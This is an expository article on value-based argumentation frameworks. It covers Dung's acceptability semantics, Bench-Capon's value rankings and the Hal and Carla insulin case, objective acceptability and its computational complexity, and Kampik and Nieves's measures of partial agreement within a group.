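# Value-based argumentation and agreement in groups whose members rank values differently

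## Arguments, attacks and ranked values

Value-based argumentation is a formal model of disputes in which the parties consider the same arguments but rank the values behind them differently. It represents a dispute as a graph in which each node is an argument and each arrow is an attack by one argument on another. Each argument has a label naming the value, such as equality or property, that accepting it would promote. A party's ranking of the values determines which attacks succeed for that party, and therefore which arguments it accepts.

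Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool who worked on artificial intelligence and law, published the model in 2002. Earlier, as a trainee policy maker in the British civil service, he had drafted arguments for ministers to use in Parliament. The model separates the arguments and attacks, which everyone shares, from the rankings of values, which vary from person to person. Researchers can therefore use it to study how far a group can agree on a conclusion while its members still rank values differently. *Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) defines a set of ways to measure this.

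### Disagreement without error

Value-based argumentation starts from an observation by Chaim Perelman, a legal philosopher who studied persuasion. When people oppose each other over a decision, he wrote, it is not because "they commit some error of logic or calculation". They may differ over which rule applies, which ends to consider or what a value means. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, illustrates this with the debate about taxes. One side wants to raise taxes to promote social equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides accept that each policy would have the effect its supporters predict, and both think that equality and enterprise are good. They differ only in which they value more, so in Bench-Capon's view only a choice between the values can resolve the dispute.

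In their 2020 survey *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use an idea from the philosopher John Searle to explain why decisions differ from questions of fact in this way. Beliefs have to fit the one actual world, so a question of fact has a right answer, and letting one's wishes decide it would be wishful thinking. When people decide what to do, they try to make the world fit their wishes, which can differ without anyone being irrational.

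A value here is a good that someone might want for its own sake, not a number. Atkinson, Prakken and Wyner (2013), in *Overview of Trevor Bench-Capon's Research*, give health, legal certainty and the sanctity of property as examples. The model records only which values a party ranks above which others, not how much more the party cares about one than another.

### Dung's framework

Bench-Capon built on an older model that did not include values. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation specifying which arguments attack which. Whether an argument is acceptable depends only on these attacks, whatever its content.

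Dung's opening example is an exchange between two people whose countries are at war. The first speaker says that his government cannot negotiate with the other government because it does not recognise his (argument *i*). The second replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise his either (argument *a*). The first adds that the other government is a terrorist government (argument *j*), which would justify withholding recognition. Arguments *i* and *a* attack each other, *j* attacks *a*, and nothing attacks *j*.

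Which arguments can a reasonable person accept together? Dung's answer takes a few definitions:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is a largest admissible set, in the sense that no other admissible set contains all of it and more.
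- The *grounded extension* is the set one gets by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding whatever they defend, then whatever the enlarged set defends, and so on until nothing new comes in.

In the example, {*a*} is not admissible, because *j* attacks *a* and *a* does not attack *j*. The set {*i*, *j*} is admissible and no other argument can be added to it, so it is the only preferred extension. It is also the grounded extension. *j* is included first because it has no attacker, and *i* is included next because *j* attacks its only attacker.

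Dung proved that every framework has at least one preferred extension, though it may be the empty set. A framework may also have several, as the tax debate shows. The argument that taxes should rise (*R*) and the argument that they should fall (*L*) attack each other. {*R*} is admissible because *R* attacks its only attacker, and {*L*} is admissible for the same reason, but no admissible set contains both. So there are two preferred extensions, {*R*} and {*L*}, and the grounded extension is empty because both arguments are attacked. A cautious reasoner accepts neither argument, while a bolder one may accept either but has no reason to prefer one.

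A reason to choose between *R* and *L* has to come from information that is not in the graph. Swapping the names *R* and *L* leaves the graph unchanged, so if a rule based only on the arrows favoured *R*, it would have to favour *L* as well.

### Adding values and audiences

Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation framework adds three things to Dung's arguments and attacks: a non-empty set of values, an assignment of exactly one value to each argument, and a set of audiences. No argument may attack itself. An argument's value is the one that accepting the argument promotes or protects. Bench-Capon's main example is a dispute over whether Hal, a diabetic, may take insulin that belongs to Carla, another diabetic. The values in this example are life and property.

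The word "audience" comes from Perelman, and in the model it means a ranking of the values, so two people with the same ranking count as one audience. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, use the tax cuts that Margaret Thatcher's government made for high earners in the 1980s to show why the audience matters. At Conservative Party conferences, where most attendees earned well, the party could argue that fairness meant letting people keep more of their earnings. This argument did not persuade most voters, who did not pay the higher rates, so the party argued to them that the benefits would "trickle down" to everyone.

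Bench-Capon and Atkinson give arguments about matters of fact the value *truth*, which every audience must rank first. If there is a train strike, the argument for taking the train fails, however much a traveller prefers comfort to speed.

Everything else follows from one rule:

> Argument A *defeats* argument B for a party if A attacks B and the party does not rank B's value above A's.

An attack therefore fails only when the party prefers the value of the argument under attack to the attacker's value. It succeeds if the two arguments share a value or if the party has no preference between their values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of Sarah, who cannot afford a holiday if she buys a new car. That is a reason against the holiday, but Sarah can ignore it if she prefers the holiday and is content to keep her old car. The same attack succeeds for someone who loves cars.

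A party can work out what it should accept by deleting the attacks that fail under its ranking and applying Dung's definitions to what remains. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) calls the remaining graph the *defeat graph*. In the tax debate, a party that ranks equality first deletes the attack of *L* on *R* and keeps the attack of *R* on *L*, so its defeat graph has one preferred extension, {*R*}. For a party that ranks enterprise first, the only preferred extension is {*L*}. Each ranking breaks the tie, and each party can give a reason for its choice. If all the arguments share a single value, no attack fails and the model is the same as Dung's.

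A slightly larger example from Bench-Capon's 2003 paper has three arguments and two values, red and blue. Argument A is red, and B and C are blue. A attacks B, and B attacks C.

- A party that ranks red first keeps both attacks. A stands because nothing attacks it. A defeats B, and with B gone nothing threatens C. The party accepts A and C.
- A party that ranks blue first deletes the attack of A on B, because it prefers B's value to A's. It keeps the attack of B on C, since both are blue. Now A and B both stand, and B defeats C. The party accepts A and B.

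Changing how the party ranks red against blue reverses the verdicts on both B and C, although the party has no opinion about C itself. The ranking determines whether B is accepted, which determines whether C is accepted.

The blue-first verdict contains both A and B, although A attacks B. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, take such a pair to mean that the party accepts B even though A is a good argument against it. They add that the party cannot then do everything its accepted arguments recommend, and should act on the *effective* ones, meaning the accepted arguments whose own attacks all succeed. Here the party does not act on A but still acknowledges it as a consideration. Some object to deleting attacks in this way, and a later section discusses their objections.

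Whether a party can still accept an argument that its values outweigh depends on which attacks the modeller includes. Bench-Capon (2002) first presented the tax example in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, where he wrote that a supporter of equality can accept that it is right to reward enterprise, only not at the expense of equality. That fits a graph in which *L*, the argument from enterprise, attacks *R* and *R* does not attack back. The equality-first party deletes the only attack and accepts both arguments. If the attack is mutual, *R* defeats *L*, and the same party has to reject *L*. Both graphs lead the party to raise taxes, but they give different lists of accepted arguments, so any measure that compares such lists between parties will depend on which graph is used.

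### Computing a party's verdict

For small graphs one can find the extension by inspection. For larger ones Bench-Capon gives a procedure:

1. Delete the attacks that fail under the party's ranking.
2. Accept every argument that no remaining argument defeats.
3. Remove the accepted arguments from the graph, together with the arguments they defeat.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when no arguments are left.

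In *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) describe the same process with labels. An argument becomes IN once all its attackers are OUT, and OUT once one of its attackers is IN. Their example is a dispute about a city development project. Arguments *a* and *b* concern sustainability, *c* and *d* economics, and *e* and *f* traffic. Argument *a* attacks *d* and *e*, *b* attacks *a*, *c* attacks *d*, *d* attacks *b*, and *f* attacks *c*.

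Without values, this graph has only one preferred extension, {*f*}. Nothing attacks *f*, so *f* is in and *c* is out. Argument *a* attacks *d*, *d* attacks *b* and *b* attacks *a*, so no admissible set can contain any of the three. Argument *e* needs *b* to defend it against *a*, so no admissible set can contain *e* either.

With a ranking, the procedure gives every argument a verdict. The table follows it for two opposite rankings.

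| | Sustainability, then economics, then traffic | Traffic, then economics, then sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fail | *d* on *b*; *f* on *c* | *a* on *d*; *a* on *e* |
| Round 1: accepted | *b*, *c*, *f* | *e*, *f* |
| Round 1: defeated | *a*, *d* | *c* |
| Round 2: accepted | *e* | *d* |
| Round 2: defeated | none | *b* |
| Round 3: accepted | none left | *a* |
| Verdict | {*b*, *c*, *e*, *f*} | {*a*, *d*, *e*, *f*} |

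In the right-hand column, accepting *f* removes *c*, which allows *d* to be accepted. Accepting *d* removes *b*, which allows *a* to be accepted. The party that cares least about sustainability therefore accepts a sustainability argument, *a*, because an economic argument removes the objection to it.

The procedure is fast. According to Bench-Capon and colleagues, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks. Checking every possible ranking is slow, because *k* values allow *k*! complete rankings, which is 3,628,800 for ten values.

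### Why a complete ranking gives exactly one verdict

Step 2 of the procedure would get stuck if every remaining argument had a defeater. Bench-Capon proved that this cannot happen if the ranking is complete (of any two values, the party prefers one) and the graph contains no cycle of attacks within a single value. Under these conditions, each party has exactly one preferred extension, and it is not empty.

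The condition on cycles is needed because a ranking of values cannot decide between arguments that share a value. Suppose three arguments with the same value attack each other in a ring. Accepting the first means rejecting the second, so the third can be accepted, but the third defeats the first. Bench-Capon likens such a ring to a paradox. A ring of two or four arguments with the same value is a dilemma, with two possible extensions and no grounds for choosing between them. He regards either kind of ring as a sign of flawed reasoning, which he thinks people should correct before bringing the arguments to a debate about what to do.

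The proof has two parts. The first shows that the ranking breaks every cycle of attacks. By assumption, the arguments in any cycle have at least two different values, and since the ranking is complete, one of these is the lowest. A path around the cycle that starts at an argument with the lowest value must eventually reach an attack by an argument with that value on one with a higher value. That attack fails, and deleting it breaks the cycle. The defeat graph therefore contains no cycles.

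The second part shows that a finite graph without cycles has exactly one preferred extension. Such a graph must contain an argument that nothing defeats. Otherwise one could walk backwards from any argument to its defeater, then to the defeater's defeater, and so on without end. Because there are finitely many arguments, the walk would eventually revisit one, which would make a cycle. Undefeated arguments need no defence, and Dung showed that adding a defended argument to an admissible set leaves the set admissible. A preferred extension is a largest admissible set, so it must contain all the undefeated arguments. It cannot contain anything they defeat, because it must be conflict-free. Once both groups are removed, the smaller graph still has no cycles, so any arguments left in it include some without a remaining defeater. If these had defeaters before, accepted arguments defeated those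 defeaters. The accepted arguments therefore defend the newly undefeated ones, and every preferred extension must contain them as well. Repeating this step settles every argument without any choice, so there is only one preferred extension. It has at least one member because the first round accepts something.

The grounded extension grows in the same way, so if a party has a complete ranking, cautious and bold reasoners accept the same arguments.

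Adding an attack of C on A to the red and blue example turns the chain into a cycle and illustrates the theorem. In Dung's framework, which ignores values, the only preferred extension is now the empty set, so no argument is accepted. A red-first party deletes the new attack, because for that party a blue argument cannot defeat a red one, and still accepts A and C. A blue-first party deletes the attack of A on B. B then defeats C, which is A's only attacker, so this party still accepts A and B.

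### Rankings with gaps

People rarely bring a finished ranking of values to a debate. Bench-Capon and colleagues think the ranking usually emerges as people argue, and they allow it to be partial, with preferences between some pairs of values but not others. Bench-Capon's 2003 definition also allows this, since it requires only that preferences be transitive and that nobody prefer a value to itself or prefer each of two values to the other. But his theorem requires a complete ranking, as the 2007 paper states explicitly. The first part of the proof relies on each cycle having a lowest value, and under a partial ranking a cycle may not have one. If a party has no preference between equality and enterprise, both attacks in the tax debate succeed for that party, and there are again two extensions, {*R*} and {*L*}.

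A gap does not always have this effect. Kampik and Nieves use an example with four arguments, each with its own value, in which *a* and *b* attack each other, *c* attacks *b*, and *d* attacks *c*. Each of their three parties has just one preference:

- The party that prefers *a*'s value to *b*'s accepts {*a*, *d*}.
- The party that prefers *b*'s value to *a*'s accepts {*b*, *d*}.
- The party that prefers *c*'s value to *d*'s accepts {*a*, *c*, *d*}.

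The parties leave almost all pairs of values unranked, yet each party has a single extension. The graph's only cycle is the mutual attack between *a* and *b*. Two of the parties rank the values of *a* and *b*, so only one of these attacks succeeds for each of them. The third ranks *c*'s value above *d*'s, so *d*'s attack on *c* fails and *c* defeats *b*. A party with no preferences would have two extensions, {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *d*}.

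There are two ways to treat a missing preference, and they can give different answers. Kampik and Nieves apply the defeat rule directly, so an attack succeeds wherever the party has no preference. Bench-Capon and colleagues also consider every complete ranking consistent with the party's preferences. Someone who puts both liberty and equality above order, without comparing the two, could complete that ranking in two ways. In the four-argument example, one party prefers *a*'s value to *b*'s and has no other preference. Under the direct rule, the party rejects *c* because *d* defeats *c*. But some completions of its ranking put *c*'s value above *d*'s, and under those the party accepts *c*. The second approach therefore leaves *c* undecided until the party settles its ranking.

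## Conclusions that every value ranking accepts

In the city development dispute, the party that cares most about sustainability and the party that cares least both accept *e* and *f*. Kim and colleagues checked the other four rankings of the three values and found that every party accepts these two arguments. Nothing attacks *f*, so every party must accept it, but *a* attacks *e*. To reject *e*, a party would have to accept *a* and rank sustainability above traffic, so that the attack succeeds. But *b* attacks *a* and has the same value, so the party needs *d* to defeat *b*, which requires ranking economics above sustainability. It also needs *f* to defeat *c*, which would otherwise defeat *d*, and this requires ranking traffic above economics. The party would then rank traffic above sustainability, so the attack on *e* would fail.

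Bench-Capon sorts arguments by the rankings that accept them:

- An argument is *objectively acceptable* if a party would accept it under every complete ranking of the values.
- It is *subjectively acceptable* if a party would accept it under at least one.
- It is *indefensible* if no ranking leads a party to accept it.

In the city dispute all six arguments are subjectively acceptable, but only *e* and *f* are objectively acceptable.

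People can agree on an objectively acceptable argument without first agreeing on their values. In *Agreeing to Differ*, Bench-Capon concludes from this that speakers who want to persuade have to argue from the listener's values rather than their own, so they may have to use reasoning that they do not find convincing themselves. He does not think this makes them insincere, because they have their own grounds for believing the conclusion.

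### Hal and Carla

In the dispute about the two diabetics, Hal loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he falls into a coma he rushes to Carla's house. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation? Bench-Capon takes the case from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman and from a reply by George Christie, a legal scholar. He builds up the dispute from these arguments:

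- *A* (life): Hal is justified, because people may use the property of others to save their own lives.
- *B* (property): It is wrong to infringe someone's property rights.
- *C* (property): If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.
- *D* (life): Hal should be allowed to take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because no one should die of poverty.
- *E* (property): Poverty is no defence for theft.
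- *F* (life): Hal is endangering Carla's life.
- *G* (fact): Carla has plenty of insulin.

Each stage in the table keeps the arguments and attacks of the stages before it.

| Stage | New attacks | Life-first party accepts | Property-first party accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coleman | *B* on *A*; *C* on *B* | *A*, *C* | *A*, *C* |
| 2. Christie | *D* on *C* | *A*, *B*, *D* | *A*, *C*, *D* |
| 3. Danger to Carla | *E* on *D*; *A* on *E*; *F* on *A*; *C* on *F* | *B*, *D*, *E*, *F* | *A*, *C*, *E* |
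| 4. Carla's supply | *G* on *F* | *A*, *B*, *D*, *G* | *A*, *C*, *E*, *G* |

In Coleman's version, a party that ranks life above property can ignore *B*'s attack on *A*. The attack would succeed for a party that ranks property above life, but *C* defeats *B*. Both parties therefore conclude that Hal may take the insulin but must compensate Carla.

Christie did not want to insist on compensation. He argued that Hal could not be obliged to pay if he had no money, so he should not be obliged to pay if he had money either. For a life-first party, *D* defeats *C*, so *B* stands but still cannot defeat *A*. For a property-first party, *D*'s attack fails, so *C* still defeats *B*. The parties now disagree about compensation but still agree that Hal was justified. Both also accept *D*, although the property-first party only acknowledges it and does not act on it.

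They no longer accept *A* for the same reason, however. One party thinks that life outweighs the objection from property, and the other thinks that compensation answers it. Paul Dunne gives a test for this difference in *Uncontested Semantics for Value-Based Argumentation*. He calls an argument *uncontested* if it belongs to a set of objectively acceptable arguments that is admissible in Dung's original sense, with no attacks deleted. In Coleman's version {*A*, *C*} is such a set, because *C* attacks *B*. In Christie's version the objectively acceptable arguments are *A* and *D*, and neither attacks *B*, so *A* is still objectively acceptable but no longer uncontested.

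Bench-Capon first tries to answer Christie with *E*, which attacks *D*, but this does not save the argument for compensation. A life-first party ignores the attack because *E* rests on property, and a property-first party could already resist *D* without *E*. Only an objection that rests on life, such as *F*, can move a life-first party. Christie can reply with *C*, since Carla's life is not in danger if Hal compensates her properly. But *C* rests on property, so it defeats *F* only for a property-first party. As a result, the life-first party rejects *A*, even though *A* rests on life, while the property-first party accepts it. *E* is the only argument that both parties accept, and Bench-Capon notes that it is also the only one of the six "enshrined in law".

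At this stage, anyone who accepts *A* must also accept *C*, and vice versa. Someone who insists on compensation has to rank property above life to protect *C* from *D*. Under that ranking *C* also defeats *F*, so *A* is accepted too. Someone who wants to defend *A* needs the same ranking and so has to accept *C*. If one person starts out defending *A* and the other *C*, each must accept the other's argument to keep their own, which Bench-Capon calls mutual persuasion.

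### Facts that everyone ranks first

In the usual version of the story, Hal checks that Carla has plenty of insulin before he takes any. This is argument *G*, and it attacks *F*. A life-first party could keep *F* and reject *A* only by ranking life above fact, which is forbidden by the rule that everyone ranks matters of fact first. If Carla has plenty of insulin, leaving it alone does nothing to protect her life, so *F* no longer applies. Bench-Capon therefore counts an argument as objectively acceptable if it survives every ranking that obeys the rule. With *G* in the graph, both parties reject *F* and accept *A* again.

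This works less well when people dispute the facts. Suppose someone claims that Carla does not have plenty of insulin (*H*). Then *G* and *H* attack each other, and since both have the value *fact*, no ranking can decide between them. The guarantee of a single verdict no longer holds, and each party has two extensions:

| | If the party believes *G* | If the party believes *H* |
|---|---|---|
| Life-first | *A*, *B*, *D*, *G* | *B*, *D*, *E*, *F*, *H* |
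| Property-first | *A*, *C*, *E*, *G* | *A*, *C*, *E*, *H* |

The life-first set with *H* should also include *E*, which Bench-Capon's list omits, because *E*'s only attacker is *A* and *F* defeats *A*. A property-first party accepts *A* whichever claim it believes, because *C* defeats *F*. A life-first party can avoid accepting *A* by believing *H*. No argument appears in all four sets, so a single disputed fact can leave no argument that everyone must accept.

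Bench-Capon concludes that a determined opponent has to accept an argument only if it survives every ranking and every way of settling the facts. He advises people to settle the facts before they argue about values, or to write them into the description of the case. This is sensible, but it leaves the problem to be solved outside the model. In the model, *G* and *H* defeat each other even if *G* is based on looking in Carla's fridge and *H* is based on a guess. A listener can then pick whichever claim is convenient, which comes close to the wishful thinking that the rule about facts was supposed to prevent.

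### Chains of arguments with the same value

In Dung's framework, which doesn't include values, Christie's argument would have backfired. *D* attacks *C*, *C* attacks *B* and *B* attacks *A*, so *D* defeats *C*, and *B* can then defeat *A*. When values are included, *A* is accepted under both rankings. A theorem by Bench-Capon explains why.

He defines a *chain* as a sequence of arguments with the same value in which each argument after the first has exactly one attacker, the argument before it. All attacks within a chain succeed, so a party that accepts the first argument also accepts the third, the fifth and so on. If an argument outside the chain defeats the first, the party accepts the second, the fourth and so on instead.

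The theorem covers graphs in which each argument has at most one attacker and no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments with the same value. To find an argument's status, we note its position in its own chain, then trace the attacks back through the earlier chains, stopping at the first chain whose value has already appeared.

- If all the chains behind it have even length, the argument is objectively acceptable when its position is odd and indefensible when its position is even.
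- If any chain behind it has odd length, some rankings accept the argument and others reject it.

If nothing defeats the first argument of a chain of even length, a party rejects the last one, which therefore cannot defeat anything in the next chain. If the chain's length is odd, the party accepts the last argument. When the party also ranks this chain's value above the next one's, that argument defeats the first argument of the next chain and reverses every verdict there. The reversal passes through any even chains between this chain and the original argument's chain if the party ranks each chain's value above that of the chain it attacks. A party that ranks the original argument's own value first is unaffected by the reversal, so the two parties disagree.

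Stopping at a repeated value is safe because a reversal can only pass from a higher value to a lower one. *D* could affect *A* only through *C* and *B*. A party would have to rank life above property, so that *D* defeats *C*, and also property above life, so that *B* defeats *A*. In Christie's version, *A* therefore has only one chain behind it, *C* followed by *B*, of length two. *C* and *B* have *D* behind them, a chain of length one, so the parties disagree about both.

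The theorem also explains why both parties accept the red argument in the earlier cycle of one red and two blue arguments. The two blue arguments form a chain behind the red one, so the red one is objectively acceptable. The same holds for every cycle of three arguments with two values, because one value always belongs to only one argument.

Bench-Capon showed in 2002 that any cycle with an odd number of arguments and exactly two values contains an objectively acceptable argument. Chains of arguments with the same value alternate between the two values around the cycle, so the number of chains is even. If the chains all had odd length, or all had even length, the total number of arguments would be even. The cycle therefore contains chains of both odd and even length, and somewhere an even chain attacks an odd one. The first argument of that odd chain is objectively acceptable.

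When four arguments attack each other in a cycle, the arguments that two parties with opposite rankings of two values both accept depend on which arguments share a value. Let *a* attack *b*, *b* attack *c*, *c* attack *d* and *d* attack *a*. If *a* and *b* have one value and *c* and *d* the other, both parties accept *a* and *c*. If *a* and *c* have one value and *b* and *d* the other, one party accepts *a* and *c*, the other accepts *b* and *d*, and they agree on nothing.

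Counting positions is no longer enough when an argument has several attackers, as *A* does once *F* is added. In an example from Bench-Capon and colleagues, an argument faces two objections, one that rests on red and has a blue answer, and one that rests on blue and has a red answer. If values are ignored, both answers succeed and everyone accepts the argument. But a party that ranks red first cannot use the blue answer, and a party that ranks blue first cannot use the red one. Each is left with an objection that defeats the argument, so the argument is indefensible.

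### The cost of checking every ranking

The obvious way to test for objective acceptability is to compute the verdict for every ranking. With 15 values, that means about 1.3 trillion computations, and Dunne notes in *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation* that some natural applications have 15 or more values.

There is probably no shortcut that always works for deciding whether some or all value rankings accept an argument. Dunne and Bench-Capon first studied the question in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* (2004), and Bench-Capon and colleagues later published full proofs. Deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable, meaning that at least one ranking accepts it, is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check a ranking that proves the answer is yes, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Deciding whether an argument is objectively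 acceptable, meaning that every ranking accepts it, is *coNP-complete*. In this case, a single ranking that rejects the argument proves that the answer is no.

The proof starts from a standard logic puzzle, where the task is to set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". For each variable, Bench-Capon and colleagues build a copy of the cycle of four with alternating values, and give each copy two values of its own. Ranking these two values selects either the pair of arguments that stands for *true* or the pair that stands for *false*. For each condition, they add an argument that attacks a main argument. The cycles attack this added argument whenever the chosen settings satisfy the condition. Some ranking accepts the main argument exactly when the puzzle has a solution,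 so a fast test for subjective acceptability would also solve the puzzle quickly.

Dunne proved that both problems stay just as hard when the attacks form a binary tree, even though Dung's framework is easy to compute on such a graph. He conjectured that they become easy if no more than two arguments share a value, but Kim and colleagues disproved this. They did find some easy cases, for example when at most two arguments share a value and the arguments can also be split into two groups with no attacks within either group. Dunne found others by drawing a graph of the values, with an arrow from one value to another if an argument with the first attacks an argument with the second. If this graph is a tree, many rankings must lead to the same verdict on a given argument. In one of his examples, which has six values, it is enough to check 16 partial rankings instead of all 720 complete ones.

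Typical cases may also be much easier than the worst ones. In *Towards Average-Case Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation*, Nofal, Dunne and Atkinson describe a program that traces attacks backwards from the argument in question and ranks values only as far as it needs to. On 428 random graphs with nine values, it examined about six rankings on average, while the simpler method of checking every ranking examined all 362,880. The average time fell from about 46 seconds to a tenth of a second. Random graphs may not resemble real disputes, and the worst case is as bad as before. But Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve few values, often only two, and running time hardly matters with so few.

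### The limits of the word "objective"

Bench-Capon connects objective acceptability with Perelman's idea of a *universal audience*, made up of everyone who understands the reasons. Changing the ranking of values cannot overturn an objectively acceptable argument, but other changes can.

A new argument can make an objectively acceptable argument lose that status. In Christie's version, *A* is objectively acceptable until *F* is added, and then half the parties reject *A*. Adding an argument that attacks none of the existing ones leaves their status unchanged, but nobody can promise that the next objection will be of that kind.

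Another is a different choice of values. Suppose that *C*, the argument from compensation, promotes fairness and not property. For a party that ranks property above both life and fairness, *C* then no longer defeats *B*, so *B* defeats *A*, and *A* stops being objectively acceptable, even in Coleman's version. Nofal and colleagues prove more generally that if no attack joins two arguments with the same value, only arguments without attackers are objectively acceptable. Agreement on a contested point therefore depends on the modeller's often debatable decision to give some arguments the same value. Compensation plausibly serves both property and fairness, and Kaci and van der Torre's *Preference-based argumentation* (2007) extends the model so that an argument can promote several values.

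Bench-Capon and colleagues later rebuilt the case with twelve arguments and four values: Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's wealth and Carla's wealth. Here, a party that ranks Carla's wealth above Hal's life rejects the argument that Hal should take the insulin. They describe a Carla with this ranking as selfish. The original model could not represent her because it had only one value for life and one for property.

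The definition also assumes that everyone considers each value good. Bench-Capon mentions that one can attack an argument by denying that its goal is worth promoting, but sets this possibility aside. A person who thinks property rights have no worth can only rank property last. In the model of Coleman's version, this person still accepts that Hal must compensate Carla, because nothing attacks *C*.

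If someone regards life and property as equally important, all the attacks in Christie's version succeed for this person under the defeat rule. This person therefore rejects *A*, even though everyone who ranks the two values, in either order, accepts it. *A* is acceptable to this person only if we assume that they will eventually choose an order.

Whether an attack succeeds sometimes depends on circumstances rather than values. *From Contexts to Values* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) models this by letting each context switch individual attacks on or off, and calls an argument *universally accepted* if it survives in every context. Suppose one legal system treats compensation as making good an infringement of property and another does not. In the second system, the attack of *C* on *B* fails, and a party that ranks property first rejects *A*. No ranking could have this effect, because *B*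 and *C* share a value. Sadowski and Chudziak generated random patterns of successful and failed attacks and tested whether value rankings could reproduce them. Rankings could reproduce 55% of the patterns with three arguments and one context, but only 0.003% of those with five arguments and two contexts. The patterns do not come from real disputes, but the result suggests that surviving every ranking is a much weaker test than surviving every combination of successful and failed attacks.

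Objective acceptability is stricter than a particular group needs, because it covers every possible ranking, including some that no member holds. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) considers only the people or systems involved, and defines an argument as collectively acceptable if it belongs to the grounded extension of every actual agent. In the four-argument example from Kampik and Nieves, only *d* is objectively acceptable, because every argument has its own value and only *d* has no attackers. Two of the three parties also accept *a*, but a yes-or-no test does not count this partial agreement, so Kampik and Nieves measure agreement by degrees.

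## Measuring how far a group agrees

A group often has to act before everyone agrees. Managers sometimes call it "disagree and commit" when a group argues about a plan and then everyone carries it out, including those who are still unconvinced. Kampik and Nieves used the phrase as their title because they think partial agreement can be enough to act on, as long as the group knows how far its members agree.

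The idea grew out of Nieves's (2017) work on formal dialogues in *Approximating agreements in argumentation dialogues*. He started from medicine, where doctors often cannot reach full consensus and where such consensus may even do harm. In his example, two transplant coordinators argue about an organ from a donor who had a bacterial infection of the heart. One fears that the recipient will catch the infection, and the other replies that antibiotics can prevent it. Nieves gives such a dialogue a list of goals, some of which have a fallback. One goal here is to find a safe organ or, failing that, one whose disease doctors can manage.

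He scores the dialogue with two numbers: the share of the goals still under consideration, and the rank of the worst result among them, where 1 is the preferred option and 2 the fallback. Suppose there are two goals, and the arguments so far achieve the first fully and the second only through its fallback. The score is (1, 2). Dropping the second goal would change the score to (1/2, 1), so the participants can see what they would gain by giving it up.

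This pair describes how well the goals have been met, not how close the participants are to one another. *Toward Consistent Agreement Approximation in Abstract Argumentation and Beyond* (Kampik and Nieves, 2021) compares the participants instead. It scores each proposal by its rank in each person's order of preference, so a higher number means less agreement. *Disagree and Commit* replaces the ranks with a similarity score between 0 and 1 and extends the method to participants who rank values differently.

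### From similarity to agreement

An *agreement scenario* consists of an argument graph, the parties' value rankings, a rule for reaching verdicts (here, preferred extensions) and a *topic*, which is the set of arguments the group wants to agree on. Arguments outside the topic can still defeat or defend those inside it, but it does not matter whether the parties agree on them.

To compare two verdicts, Kampik and Nieves count the topic arguments on which they match:

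> similarity = (topic arguments both accept + topic arguments both leave out) ÷ (number of topic arguments)

Identical verdicts score 1, and verdicts that differ on every topic argument score 0. The number of arguments on which two verdicts differ is their *Hamming distance*, a measure also common in the study of voting.

A party's *degree of satisfaction* with a proposed verdict is the similarity between the proposal and the party's own verdict. If the party has several extensions, the closest one counts. To score the whole group, one considers every subset of the topic as a possible proposal and looks for the best:

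- The *degree of minimal agreement* is the best score any proposal can get when its score is the satisfaction of the least satisfied party.
- The *degree of mean agreement* is the best score when the parties' average satisfaction counts.
- The *degree of median agreement* is the best score when the satisfaction of the middle party counts, or the average of the middle two if the number of parties is even.

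If *T* is the topic and *s*ᵢ(*V*) is party *i*'s satisfaction with proposal *V*, minimal agreement is the maximum over all *V* ⊆ *T* of the minimum over all *i* of *s*ᵢ(*V*). The other two degrees replace the inner minimum with the mean or the median.

A proposal can be any subset of the topic, even one that no party could accept as a whole. In the tax debate, one party accepts only *R* (taxes should rise) and the other only *L* (taxes should fall), so their verdicts have a similarity of 0. But a proposal to accept both arguments, or neither, matches each party on one of the two. Minimal agreement is therefore 1/2, although no government can raise and lower the same tax at once. The score shows how far each party would have to move to meet the others, but the position where they meet may not be a workable policy. Kampik and Nieves mainly use the measure to assess how well judgments align,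 not to choose a joint one.

In the version of the tax debate where only *L* attacks *R*, the supporter of equality accepts both arguments. This raises mean agreement from 1/2 to 3/4, although the two people want the same taxes as before. Minimal agreement is still 1/2.

### A worked example

The three parties in the four-argument example are Ann, who accepts {*a*, *d*}, Ben, who accepts {*b*, *d*}, and Cleo, who accepts {*a*, *c*, *d*}. The topic contains all four arguments.

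Ann and Ben both accept *d* and both leave out *c*, so their similarity is 2/4, or 1/2. Ann and Cleo differ only on *c*, which gives 3/4. Ben and Cleo agree only on *d*, which gives 1/4.

Four arguments allow 16 proposals. The table shows how satisfied each party is with five of them.

| Proposal | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Lowest | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *d*} | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
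| {*b*, *d*} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/12 | 1/2 |
| {*a*, *c*, *d*} | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| {*d*} | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 7/12 | 1/2 |

Minimal agreement is 1/2. Ben and Cleo differ on three arguments, so any proposal goes against one of them on at least two, and {*a*, *d*} goes against no member on more than two.

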